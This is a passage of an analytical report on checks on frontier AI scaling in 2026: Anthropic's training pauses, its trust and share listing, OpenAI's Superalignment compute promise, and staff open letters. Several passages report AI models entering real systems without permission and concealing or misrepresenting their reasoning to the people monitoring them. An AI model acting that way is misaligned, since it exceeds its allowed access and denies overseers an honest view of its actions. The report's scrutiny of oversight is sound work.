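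Anthropic replies that it acted "proactively, to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Amodei adds that the company has at many points given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. He doesn't deny that the example is meant to be seen, and his "Race to the Top" depends on rivals knowing about responsible practices so that they can copy them. Mowshowitz objects that by staying at the front Anthropic also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence, and that copying its safety practices does little to offset this if those practices are inadequate.

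### A lawsuit against slowing down together

Each lab would lose less by slowing down if its rivals slowed down at the same time. But antitrust law exists to prevent competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. On September 18 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to such an agreement. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

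The subscribers may find it hard to win, because several executives can favour the same policy without having agreed on anything, and American law generally lets competitors jointly ask the government for rules. But the suit makes private talks between the companies riskier, and they would need such talks to settle how long a pause should last and how each could check the others. Anthropic had already worded its position carefully in August, calling for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for coordinated pacing. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

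A company can legally slow down alone, as Anthropic did when it postponed one run and kept its research going. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving wants a lab to go much further. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a lab that stops all its frontier training runs, and perhaps its small experiments too, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and resumes if nobody else follows. That last condition would make a long pause less damaging for the lab. It might also increase the legal risk, because a plain delay looks less like an offer to rivals than a public promise to stay stopped only if they stop too.

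### Restraint without a rule

Anthropic made all four decisions after it had removed its duty to pause, so the old pledge cannot have caused them. On the public evidence, they were voluntary restraint, since no director, trustee or safety officer is known to have overruled a colleague who wanted to go ahead. The US government, by contrast, did constrain Anthropic in June, when it ordered the company to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Malwarebytes' *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 “abruptly disabled” after US gov. ban* (2026) reported that Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it could not verify every user's nationality. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and tried to restore access as soon as possible.

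The leaders' voluntary delay of training weakens the suspicion that they dropped the pledge in order to race without interruption. It also weakens one of their arguments for dropping it. Anthropic had said that pausing alone could make the world less safe by letting careless rivals set the pace. Nine months later it delayed a major run alone and described the delay as responsible. Both positions make sense if only long delays let rivals set the pace, but then Anthropic could have kept a written duty to delay for, say, up to six weeks.

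Amodei now wants the law to block training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds until safety and security have improved to match. This is close to what Anthropic promised in 2023, except that it would bind every company and someone other than Anthropic would enforce it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan something similar about the August pauses, asking for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" in place of "ad hoc decisions to slow down."

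Anthropic's remaining governance structures may have had an indirect influence. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report in October covered alignment and security, among other areas, and the November delay was meant to improve both. The duty to publish such reports could have put pressure on Anthropic's leaders even though nobody could order them to stop, but Anthropic has not said that it did.

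### The five questions

1. **Was the rule written beforehand?** No. Anthropic set the standard for its next run when it was nearly ready to begin. The 14-day wait is now a written commitment for future models, so people will be able to judge later whether the company kept it.
2. **Who could say no?** The company's leaders could. The embedded evaluators can examine and criticise, but have no known veto.
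3. **Did they?** They held back their own projects. Twice that meant training: some RL in August and one pretraining run in November.
4. **What did it cost?** The clearest losses are about two months of public sales in spring and six weeks on a major run. Anthropic has not published the revenue it gave up or shown that its chips did less work.
5. **What else could explain the outcome?** The summer's incidents explain the August pause. A natural gap between runs, fear of theft after the cryptography findings, or pressure from critics and lawmakers could each explain part of the November delay. A run that stays on hold after January, while a rival launches a better model, would be much stronger evidence that safety is the reason.

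## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and stock-market listing

Amodei announced the November delay, and there is no sign that anyone outside management had asked for it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that could one day insist on such a delay, elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Its trustees earn nothing extra when Anthropic makes more money. When the company listed its shares on November 19, 2026, the trust kept its right to elect those directors, and the seven co-founders gained control of nearly every other shareholder vote.

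### Who the trustees are

The trust has five seats but had only four trustees in October 2026. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes them. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on security. When Bernanke joined in June, Anthropic said that trustees hold no shares in the company and are paid only for their time.

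The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. They must notify the board's nominating committee before they appoint anyone, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). One member of that committee is Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, the chair of its board and the chief executive's sister. Stock-exchange rules normally reserve such committees for independent directors. Anthropic is exempt because a single body, the trust, controls most of the board, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains. The trust's power over the board therefore helps a co-founder get early notice of new trustees.

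### How the listing changed the board

The trust acts through a single share, called Class T, which carries no claim on profits. The founders now hold a similar share, Class F, through a jointly owned company. Class F carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, however many ordinary shares Anthropic issues. The public's Class A shares carry the other 49.9 per cent.

The table compares the listed company with the arrangement that loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, described in early October.

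| Board seats | Who elected them before the listing | Who elects them now |
|---|---|---|
| Two, held by Dario and Daniela Amodei | Holders of common shares | A general vote, in which the founders have 50.1 per cent |
| One, previously held by Yasmin Razavi | Investors with voting preferred shares | The same general vote |
| Four | The trust | The trust, though one seat needs an additional approval |

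Investors lost the most influence. Amazon and Google own about 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of Anthropic, but their shares have no vote on general matters. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that they would generally be unable to affect any shareholder vote. Lichtenberg calculates that the founders could give away 98 per cent of their shares and still direct the majority vote.

A majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share. If they cannot agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. According to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a founder can lose a say in the decision by quitting, dying, selling too many shares, or giving the others cause for removal. The share lapses if the number of remaining founders stays below three for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date.

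### Whether the trust can stop a training run

Press accounts disagree about the trust's powers. On October 22, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reported that the trust could block important decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. Four days later, the company filed its prospectus, which describes the company to potential investors.

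The prospectus gives the trust no such veto. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust can elect and remove its directors, but its share carries no other vote on general shareholder matters. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) adds that the filing explicitly denies trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. In 2023, Anthropic similarly said it did not expect the trust to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy.

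The filing is better evidence than the newspaper account because a company that sells shares can face lawsuits if it leaves important facts out of its prospectus, and a hidden right to stop training would be very important to Anthropic's investors. An unpublished agreement could still, in theory, include terms that the filing omits.

The newspaper may have had two narrower rights in mind, one of which is a right to advance notice. According to loops, Anthropic must tell the trust before it takes certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or letting a majority of its shares change hands. The trustees could then ask their directors to object. Neither example concerns training a model or releasing it to customers.

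The other is the trustees' right, under the Responsible Scaling Policy, to reject a risk report that relies heavily on comparison with rivals' models. This is the closest they come to a direct say over scaling, but Anthropic could presumably write another report with a different argument. The board can also remove the right by amending the policy without the trustees' consent.

### How others can change the trust

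From the start, a large enough supermajority of Anthropic's shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' agreement, according to the company's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic did not publish the size of that supermajority.

loops read the company's charter in autumn 2026 and found no provision for overriding the trustees. Converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of several classes of shareholder. loops concluded that the override must be in the trust agreement, which was still private. A voting agreement that might oblige the trust to choose directors in a particular way was also still private.

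The listing brought employees into the arrangement by giving them Class E shares, which have no economic value and carry votes only on certain matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. On that reading, the founders cannot do it alone, which gives the trustees some protection, though how much depends on whether employees would ever side with them against the people who run the company.

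### A dispute over a training run

Suppose Anthropic is about to begin a large RL run. The trustees think it unsafe, Amodei wants to go ahead, and all four of the trust's board seats are filled.

The trustees first have to hear about the run. No published rule requires Anthropic to tell them, and the next risk report may be months away. Their best source would be the board's safety and risk committee. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. According to loops, both hold seats that the trust fills.

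On the first day, the trustees can tell Amodei and the directors what they think and request an outside review, but neither step obliges Amodei to wait.

Within about a week, the trust's four directors could propose a halt and win the vote by four to three. However, they owe their duties to the company and must judge the danger for themselves rather than act as the trustees' delegates. The proposal would fail if one of them believed Amodei.

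The trustees could then replace that director. Delaware law generally lets a shareholder who owns a whole class of shares act by signing a document, without calling a meeting, so the formal step might take a day unless the charter or trust agreement requires longer. Unless the trustees had a candidate ready, they would need far longer to find someone qualified, free of conflicts and willing to join a board to overrule its chief executive. If the dissenting director held the seat that needs an additional approval, whoever gives that approval could delay the replacement.

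The dispute would also become public, because a listed American company has to report a change of directors within four business days. Staff, suppliers and shareholders could start to respond before the new board had settled in.

If the new board orders a halt, the founders cannot use their 50.1 per cent to reverse it. Under Delaware law, directors run the company, and the founders cannot elect or remove the four directors the trust chose. The board could also dismiss Amodei as chief executive, though he would remain a director because the founders control that seat.

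That would leave the founders two ways to resist. They could ask employees to help them change the trust, and employees would have reason to agree, since many own shares that would lose value in a long halt. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly the whole staff sided with the chief executive within three days. The founders could also threaten to leave. They include the chief science officer and the chief compute officer, whom Anthropic would struggle to replace. If five of the seven left and nobody took their places, their special share would lapse after 90 days, giving the trustees more formal authority over a much weaker company.

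All this would probably take weeks, and the run could continue in the meantime. Pretraining lasts long enough that a late halt would still matter, but a short RL run could finish before the trustees had found a new director. A halt of a few weeks might be over before the founders and employees could organise a vote. The trust is therefore better placed to secure a short, well-argued delay than an open-ended one, provided its directors support the delay from the start.

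### Three years of appointments

The trust gained its power over the board in stages. Anthropic promised in 2023 that the trust would elect a majority of directors within four years. The trust acquired the right to a fourth seat in February 2026 and filled it in April, ahead of the deadline, when Anthropic announced that the trust had chosen Narasimhan. Critics had complained that the trust was slow to fill earlier seats, and its defenders answered that no single appointment had ever had a fixed date.

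In more than three years, directors chosen by the trust held a working majority for only weeks. Jay Kreps, a software executive whom the trust had put on the board in 2024, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had still not replaced him by early October. That left three directors whom the trust had chosen and three whom it had not. The charter in force at the time let the chief executive, Amodei, break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. He could therefore have decided the matter himself even if all three of the trust's directors had voted to stop a training run.

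In February 2026, Anthropic made the biggest change to its rules when it dropped its pledge to pause. The trust had filled at most three of its board seats by then, so its directors could not have blocked the change without help from a founder or the investors' director. It is not known whether they wanted to block it.

The trustees have changed often. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on LessWrong, records that two of the original five left, one in December 2023 and one in April 2024. The second was Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. In January 2026 Anthropic announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's supreme court, but he was not a trustee in October. By then Shah was the only original trustee left. When Anthropic listed, two of the four trustees had served for less than six months.

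Turnover matters because trustees have to judge when the company's leaders are wrong about a difficult technical question, and new trustees depend heavily on those same leaders to explain it. There is no public sign that the trust employs its own technical staff, and no public record that it has changed, delayed or stopped a scaling decision.

### The sceptics and the defenders

The LessWrong post raises the possibility that anyone who read the trust agreement might see at once that the trustees have no real power, and outsiders still cannot rule this out. This could happen without any bad intent, because a trust that has to act against people with enormous financial incentives needs very careful drafting, and a small gap could defeat it. The prospectus answers part of this worry by confirming the right to elect and remove four directors. It is still unclear what would happen to the trustees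 if the founders and employees turned against them.

Another complaint is that the trustees are too close to the people they supervise. Stokel-Walker reports that the founders helped to select the first trustees, who then chose their successors in consultation with the company. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, called the reliance on five people's judgement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." He thought the founders' role in the selection might help to preserve the mission or might cast doubt on the trustees' independence. The trustees would not lose money from a pause, so they lack the financial motive that worries critics of OpenAI's board. But they could still come to share the founders' views if they choose like-minded successors.

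Mowshowitz's more specific criticism is that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees' backgrounds support this. A central banker, a security expert, a health executive and a physicist could judge whether Anthropic follows sensible procedures, but none is known, as Christiano was, for research on whether a model might deceive its developers.

Defenders answer that the trust was always a backstop against the company losing sight of its mission, and should not be expected to manage models. Its power to replace directors can work without being used if the chief executive, knowing that four seats could change hands, keeps those directors informed and drops plans they would reject. The directors also know that the trust decides whether they stay. An investor who wanted Anthropic to put profit first could not take over the board by buying shares, because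 the trust fills four seats no matter who owns the shares.

The last of these claims is the strongest because it follows from the charter and doesn't depend on guessing anyone's motives. The claim about deterrence is harder to believe for most of 2026, when the trust's directors could not outvote the others. It would be more persuasive if minutes showed that Anthropic's leaders had changed a training plan because they expected the board to object.

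The trust may matter more later. The founders have worked together for years and say that they share its purpose, so for now it mostly supervises people who support it. Once most of them have left and their share has lapsed, the trust will be the most powerful shareholder. Jesse Fried, who co-wrote the paper on mission guardians, told Fortune (2026) that such a structure should be judged by this later period: "You have to look beyond who are the people there now." His comment was about OpenAI, but it also applies to a trust with no expiry date. A trust full of weak appointees would therefore do more harm in 2040 than it could today.

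### What directors must do, and who can sue them

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh profit against the interests of people the company affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. They can therefore delay a dangerous model, but the law protects them almost as well if they go ahead with it. Delaware's statute treats directors as having done their duty if their decision was informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgement could have made it. A director could easily meet that standard by arguing that the company should stay ahead of less careful rivals, an argument also available to OpenAI's directors.

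Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. In a listed company they need to own 2 per cent of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At the offer price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, which many funds and some individuals could afford. A member of the public harmed by a model could sue over the harm, but could not use this law to challenge the decision to train the model. The trust owns one share with no economic value, so it does not qualify either. Most shareholders bought their shares to make money, so they are more likely to complain that the directors were too cautious.

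Anthropic prepared for that complaint by warning in its prospectus that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with shareholders' "short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests" and could reduce the value of their shares. It said it had already forgone profit, for example, by choosing not to build image and video generators so that it could use the computing power for research and safety. Investors who have read such warnings will find it harder to claim after a delay that Anthropic deceived them.

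The warnings give the directors room to slow down but do not oblige them to. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He took it to mean that the company would admit outside evaluators on its own but would slow its work only if the whole industry did. Five weeks later, Anthropic unilaterally postponed a pretraining run. This suggests that the prospectus, which describes what the leaders may do, is a poor guide to their actual decisions.

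The listing had two opposite effects on what a pause would cost. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, and that about $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fell due in the twelve months after September 30. It could therefore pay those bills during a pause of several months. But its longer-term commitments total roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and it can meet them only if revenue keeps growing. Some of its suppliers also have contractual rights over its financing and unpaid rent. There is no evidence that any of them has used those rights to press for faster training, but a long pause would give them a reason to do so, regardless of the voting rights their shares carry.

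### The five questions

1. **Was the rule written beforehand?** The trust's right to elect directors dates from 2023, before any known dispute. No public document names a danger that would oblige the trustees to use it.
2. **Who could say no?** A majority of the board could refuse a training run. The trustees can choose most of that majority, and can reject some risk reports, but have no veto over training or release.
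3. **Did they?** There is no public record of the trustees removing a director, rejecting a report or opposing a scaling decision.
4. **What did it cost?** The trust has caused no known delay. Its existence did not deter investors, who bought the shares despite the warning that the company might put its mission first.
5. **What else could explain the outcome?** The trustees may have agreed with every decision, objected in private, or lacked the information to object. Publishing the trust agreement and the advice they gave on the February 2026 policy would help to separate these explanations.

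## Safety staff as a check on scaling

Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's safety committee rely on employees to tell them what a model can do. The people who test models, monitor them and study how to control them usually learn of a danger before any director does. They can influence a scaling decision by producing evidence, controlling computing power, having sign-off authority, threatening to leave or speaking publicly.

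Evidence of risk helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. As Caputo noted in 2024, if OpenAI's Preparedness team found a risk, the Safety Advisory Group above it could decide that it was not a real problem and recommend no action. A guaranteed share of computing power supports safety research on large models and leaves less for scaling, because both need the same chips. A required sign-off is a stronger check, because work cannot continue until the person responsible agrees. OpenAI's staff can now pause a run after a severe alert, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has to approve its risk reports, but there is no sign that a safety team at either company has a general veto over training.

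A threat to leave works best when many employees make it together, as nearly all of OpenAI's did in November 2023 to demand their chief executive's return. One person's resignation is much weaker. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes safety researchers who feel trapped because they believe less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Benton left in late August to join METR, where he hopes to show that independent checks on the companies are possible.

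The size of a safety team does not measure its influence on scaling decisions. A company can double the team while giving the new people few chips, no right to approve anything and contracts that forbid criticism. Headcount is also becoming a worse measure of how much work a team does. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents at the company worked six times as many hours as employees.

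### Superalignment and the promised computing power

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems far smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, a researcher, led it. The company promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received close to the promised 20%. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that its regular quarterly budget was far smaller, and that OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

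Nobody told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing per year by July 2023. The promise could have meant 20 units every year for four years. It could also have meant 20 units in total, delivered either at 5 units a year or at one or two units a year at first, with most of the total in the fourth year. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI could give the team almost nothing until mid-2026 without breaking the promise.

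The words "secured to date" also meant that the amount stayed fixed as the company grew. If OpenAI's computing tripled every year, safety research would receive, even on the most generous reading, 20 per cent of the total in the first year, 7 per cent in the second and less than 1 per cent in the fourth. Outsiders who remembered only the 20 per cent figure would have expected far more.

The team published some research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but the shortage of chips held back its more ambitious ideas. Five of Kahn's sources said the problem got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman, while another said it had existed from the beginning. The two accounts are compatible, because the team had depended on Sutskever, the only member with enough standing to argue successfully for its chips, and he never returned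 to work after Altman's reinstatement.

Sutskever and Leike left in mid-May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Goldman (2024) relayed a report that their work would become part of the company's broader research.

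That summer, in a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2024), a group of senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the promise. OpenAI replied that it would do so over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). In a post quoted by NDTV, Altman added that the 20 per cent was for "safety efforts across the entire company".

This broader reading is much easier to satisfy because product filters and routine monitoring, which OpenAI already had, could qualify as safety efforts, depending on who counts. It is also hard to reconcile with the original announcement, which introduced one team and described one research problem. OpenAI may have satisfied this reading, but it has not published the figures that would show it.

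### The price of leaving and speaking

Until May 2024, departing employees risked a great deal of money if they criticised OpenAI. Kahn reports that they had to sign an agreement not to disparage the company or reveal that the non-disparagement clause existed. If they broke the agreement, OpenAI could take back shares they had already earned. Anyone who refused to sign would also lose their shares.

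These agreements weakened two ways staff can exert pressure. A resignation puts more pressure on a company when investors, recruits and regulators learn the reason for it, and the agreements made it expensive to disclose that reason. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs, their shares or both.

After the news site Vox revealed the terms, Altman said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. He also said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. Even if that is true, the threat alone could have kept people quiet. In its reply to the senators on July 31, OpenAI pledged not to enforce the agreements, except where both sides had promised not to disparage each other.

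In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, published a letter asking companies to allow criticism about risks. The Hill quotes their complaint that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be at fault. Senator Chuck Grassley then wrote to Altman about OpenAI's agreements (Grassley, 2024). Whistleblower law is also a problem, because it traditionally protects people who report illegal acts, and training a dangerous model may be legal. A researcher who goes to a journalist because a training run seems reckless could therefore have less protection than one who reports invoice fraud.

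Many safety researchers left anyway. Fortune (2024) listed eight more departures by late August, including John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders. According to Caputo, almost half of the company's safety researchers had left since the change of board. Some may have left for other reasons, but the departures caused no known delay to training. OpenAI had started training its next model by the end of May, within two weeks of Leike's resignation.

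OpenAI has kept reorganising its safety work. By July 2026 Joshua Achiam no longer headed its Mission Alignment team, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* on Mowshowitz's blog thezvi. The disputed report that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team came at the end of that month. In October OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers who then warned its board committee that their former colleagues were afraid to speak. A reorganisation does not necessarily reduce the amount of safety work, and specialists who sit with product teams may hear about problems sooner. But it separates people who might have objected together, and a new manager may feel less bound by a promise made to a team that no longer exists.

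Anthropic has tolerated at least one public disagreement. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the company, saying that AI labs were gambling with people's lives. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. There is no sign that Hubinger lost his job or his team over this. This shows that a senior employee can speak freely at Anthropic, but his remark did not oblige the company to do anything.

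### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and 1,324 by early August (Simon Willison's blog).

The signers warned that companies might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow AI down deliberately. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

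The signers' views varied widely. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent not to plan for one. His colleague Micah Carroll thought that an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development, might soon become urgent.

The AI researcher Andrew Trask compared the signatures with the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn.

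| Company | Signatures on July 28 | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The shares are a poor measure of how many researchers were worried, because the LinkedIn totals also include people in jobs such as sales and recruitment. The shares also partly reflect how safe employees felt signing. Dario Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders signed, so their employees had nothing to fear from signing too. At OpenAI, the chief scientist and the head of safety signed, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that the company had helped shape the wording. Both companies endorsed the letter within hours.

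The letter was an appeal to the government by leaders and staff together, so it is a poor test of whether staff can stop leaders who want to go ahead. It did make it harder for the leaders who signed to argue later that a slowdown was unthinkable. In his November essay, Amodei mentions two White House steps that came close to what the signers wanted: an accord that encouraged companies to accept embedded evaluators, and a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Nobody has shown that the letter led to either, and neither gives anyone the power to slow a training run.

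### Did the letter cause the training pauses?

When Anthropic disclosed its training pause, a few weeks after OpenAI disclosed its own, some people in the industry credited the letter. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee who had signed the letter, asked whether this was a "Pacing the frontier success story". The dates make it unlikely that the letter led to OpenAI's pause.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
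|---|---|
| July 19 | OpenAI begins to stop the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses the breach |
| July 28 | Employees publish the letter |
| July 29 | thezvi mentions a recent podcast in which Altman said OpenAI had halted some work |
| July 30 | Anthropic reports that its own models entered real systems without permission |
| August | Anthropic pauses riskier training environments for several weeks |
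| August 31 | Anthropic discloses that pause |

Altman had described a halt by the day after the letter appeared, so OpenAI almost certainly decided to stop some of the work before the letter came out. Axios reported him saying that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. OpenAI's leaders had worked on the letter's text before publication, and they may have discussed the letter and the pause at the same time. But the breach is enough to explain the pause, and it probably also persuaded many people to sign the letter.

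The timing makes it more plausible that the letter had an effect at Anthropic, which paused some training afterward, but the company's own incidents better explain the pause. In mid-August Anthropic was also insisting that it did not need to slow down, which is unlikely if its employees' letter had just persuaded it to.

The letter may have had more influence on what the companies were willing to admit. Anthropic mentioned it in the post disclosing the pause, and again called for a coordinated way to pace the industry. After more than a thousand employees had called slowing down responsible, the company could present an embarrassing pause as part of a shared effort. Roon hoped that next time the labs would act before an accident.

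### Anthropic reassigns its engineers

Moving people between teams can slow scaling without any formal refusal. Nolan reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April 2026. The move began more than three months before the letter. Because it took people away from products, it probably slowed new features more than new models.

The later transfers affected scaling directly. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees indefinitely from its pretraining, RL and inference teams to alignment and security. At the end of November it was moving more than 100 others from the same teams to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards.

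Tadepalli's formula, in which progress depends on research labour raised to the power 0.55, gives a rough estimate of how much the transfers would slow progress. If the three teams had 1,000 people and lost 150 while keeping all their chips, their progress would slow by about 9 per cent, or roughly a month over a full year. The team size is invented, but if it is roughly right, the transfers could slow Anthropic more than its six-week pretraining delay, which Lifland estimated set the company back two to three days.

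AI agents could make up for some of the lost labour, but Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention had become the limit on what agents could produce at Anthropic, and that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. When an experienced researcher changes teams, the old team loses that person's attention. The loss would be smaller if the people who moved were the ones their old teams could most easily spare, or if they returned in January.

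Anthropic's leaders decided on the transfers, which shows restraint on their part. Worried employees may have helped persuade them, but no public evidence shows that anyone working on safety could have required the transfers.

### Employees' fears about unreleased models

In late November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI described their worries to Mills (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. In internal tests, the models had become difficult or impossible to contain. Some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

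Some insiders thought these problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees felt that executives no longer appreciated how severe the risks were, and researchers feared that executives would put profit first.

Mills' article draws on two dozen sources, a high number for a report of this kind, and its account matches public statements by people such as Hubinger. But two dozen is a tiny fraction of the roughly 16,000 people who work at the two companies, and some of the sources were outsiders. Worried employees also have more reason than contented ones to talk to a journalist. The article establishes that the debate was serious, but not how many employees took each side.

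Six days later Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next pretraining run. An Anthropic spokesperson had already told Mills about delays to pretraining to allow for more security, so the timing does not show that the article forced the decision. Internal objections could still have contributed, since the debate was older than the article. The Anthropic spokesperson also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and an OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

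The distinction matters because one option under discussion was to reserve the strongest models for internal use. If the companies do this, they will satisfy employees who object to releases but still use the models those employees fear to help build more capable ones.

### What the numbers count

The best public figures for safety work cover different things and cannot be added together.

| What it measures | Figure | What is missing |
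|---|---|---|
| People who work on safety at OpenAI | About 200, in Zico Kolter's testimony of May 2026; about 2 per cent of the LinkedIn total in July | Which jobs count, and how many of these people can delay anything |
| Product engineers whom Anthropic moved to security | About 150, from April 2026 | How many people already worked on security |
| Technical staff whom Anthropic moved from capability teams | Dozens, then more than 100 | The size of the teams they left, and how long the second group will stay away |
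| Computing that OpenAI promised to safety | 20 per cent of what it had secured by July 2023 | How much it delivered, and to what kind of work |
| Computing that OpenAI uses to monitor its models | Roughly 20 per cent on top of the inference being monitored | How much of all its inference it monitors |

The last two rows have the same percentage by coincidence. OpenAI could spend heavily on monitoring and still give very little to research on controlling future models.

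There appears to be no current public figure for the share of computing that either company devotes to safety. To be useful, such a figure would have to separate research on future models from pre-launch tests and from filters on products already for sale. It would also help to know how many requests for chips each safety team made and how many the company refused, because OpenAI's refusals in 2023 and 2024 were better evidence of its safety team's access to computing than the company's promise was.

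### Whether safety work helps companies scale

Some critics think safety staff speed up scaling by making dangerous models safe enough to sell. A company that cannot stop a model from helping hackers may be unable to sell it. Once the safety team builds filters that work, the company can earn back the cost of training and pay for the next model.

Suppose training a larger model costs 10 units and the model would earn 30 if it were safe enough to sell. Without a safety team, the company sees a 25 per cent chance that the model will be safe enough, so it expects to earn 7.5 and does not train it. A good safety team's work raises the chance to 60 per cent and the expected earnings to 18, which leads the company to train the larger model.

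Events in 2026 fit this argument fairly well. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public but later sold a stronger model with safeguards. thezvi argues that moving more resources into alignment would serve the labs' own interests, because customers would adopt the models faster even if raw progress slowed a little. Investors do not seem to mind either. Ortutay reports that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day it announced its delay, though investors had several other pieces of news to react to.

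Still, the argument is weaker than its supporters think. If companies would build the models anyway, to use internally or to stay ahead of a rival, safety work mainly makes those models less dangerous. A safety team whose work is needed for a launch also has some bargaining power, because its members can refuse to call a model ready.

The argument is more useful for predicting which safety work a company will fund. Filters, reliability work and tests of the next product help sell a model. Research on systems that do not exist yet does not improve a current product, and the company loses money if it finds evidence that a training run should stop. OpenAI's treatment of Superalignment matches this prediction. After the company disbanded the team, Altman and Greg Brockman described an approach that put much more emphasis on testing models in development than on theories about future ones. They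 may have thought this was better science, and many researchers would agree, but such testing is also the safety work that fits most easily into a launch schedule.

### The five questions

1. **Was the rule written beforehand?** OpenAI made its promise of computing power ten months before it disbanded the team, but never defined how to measure it. The letter of July 2026 contained no rule for any company to follow.
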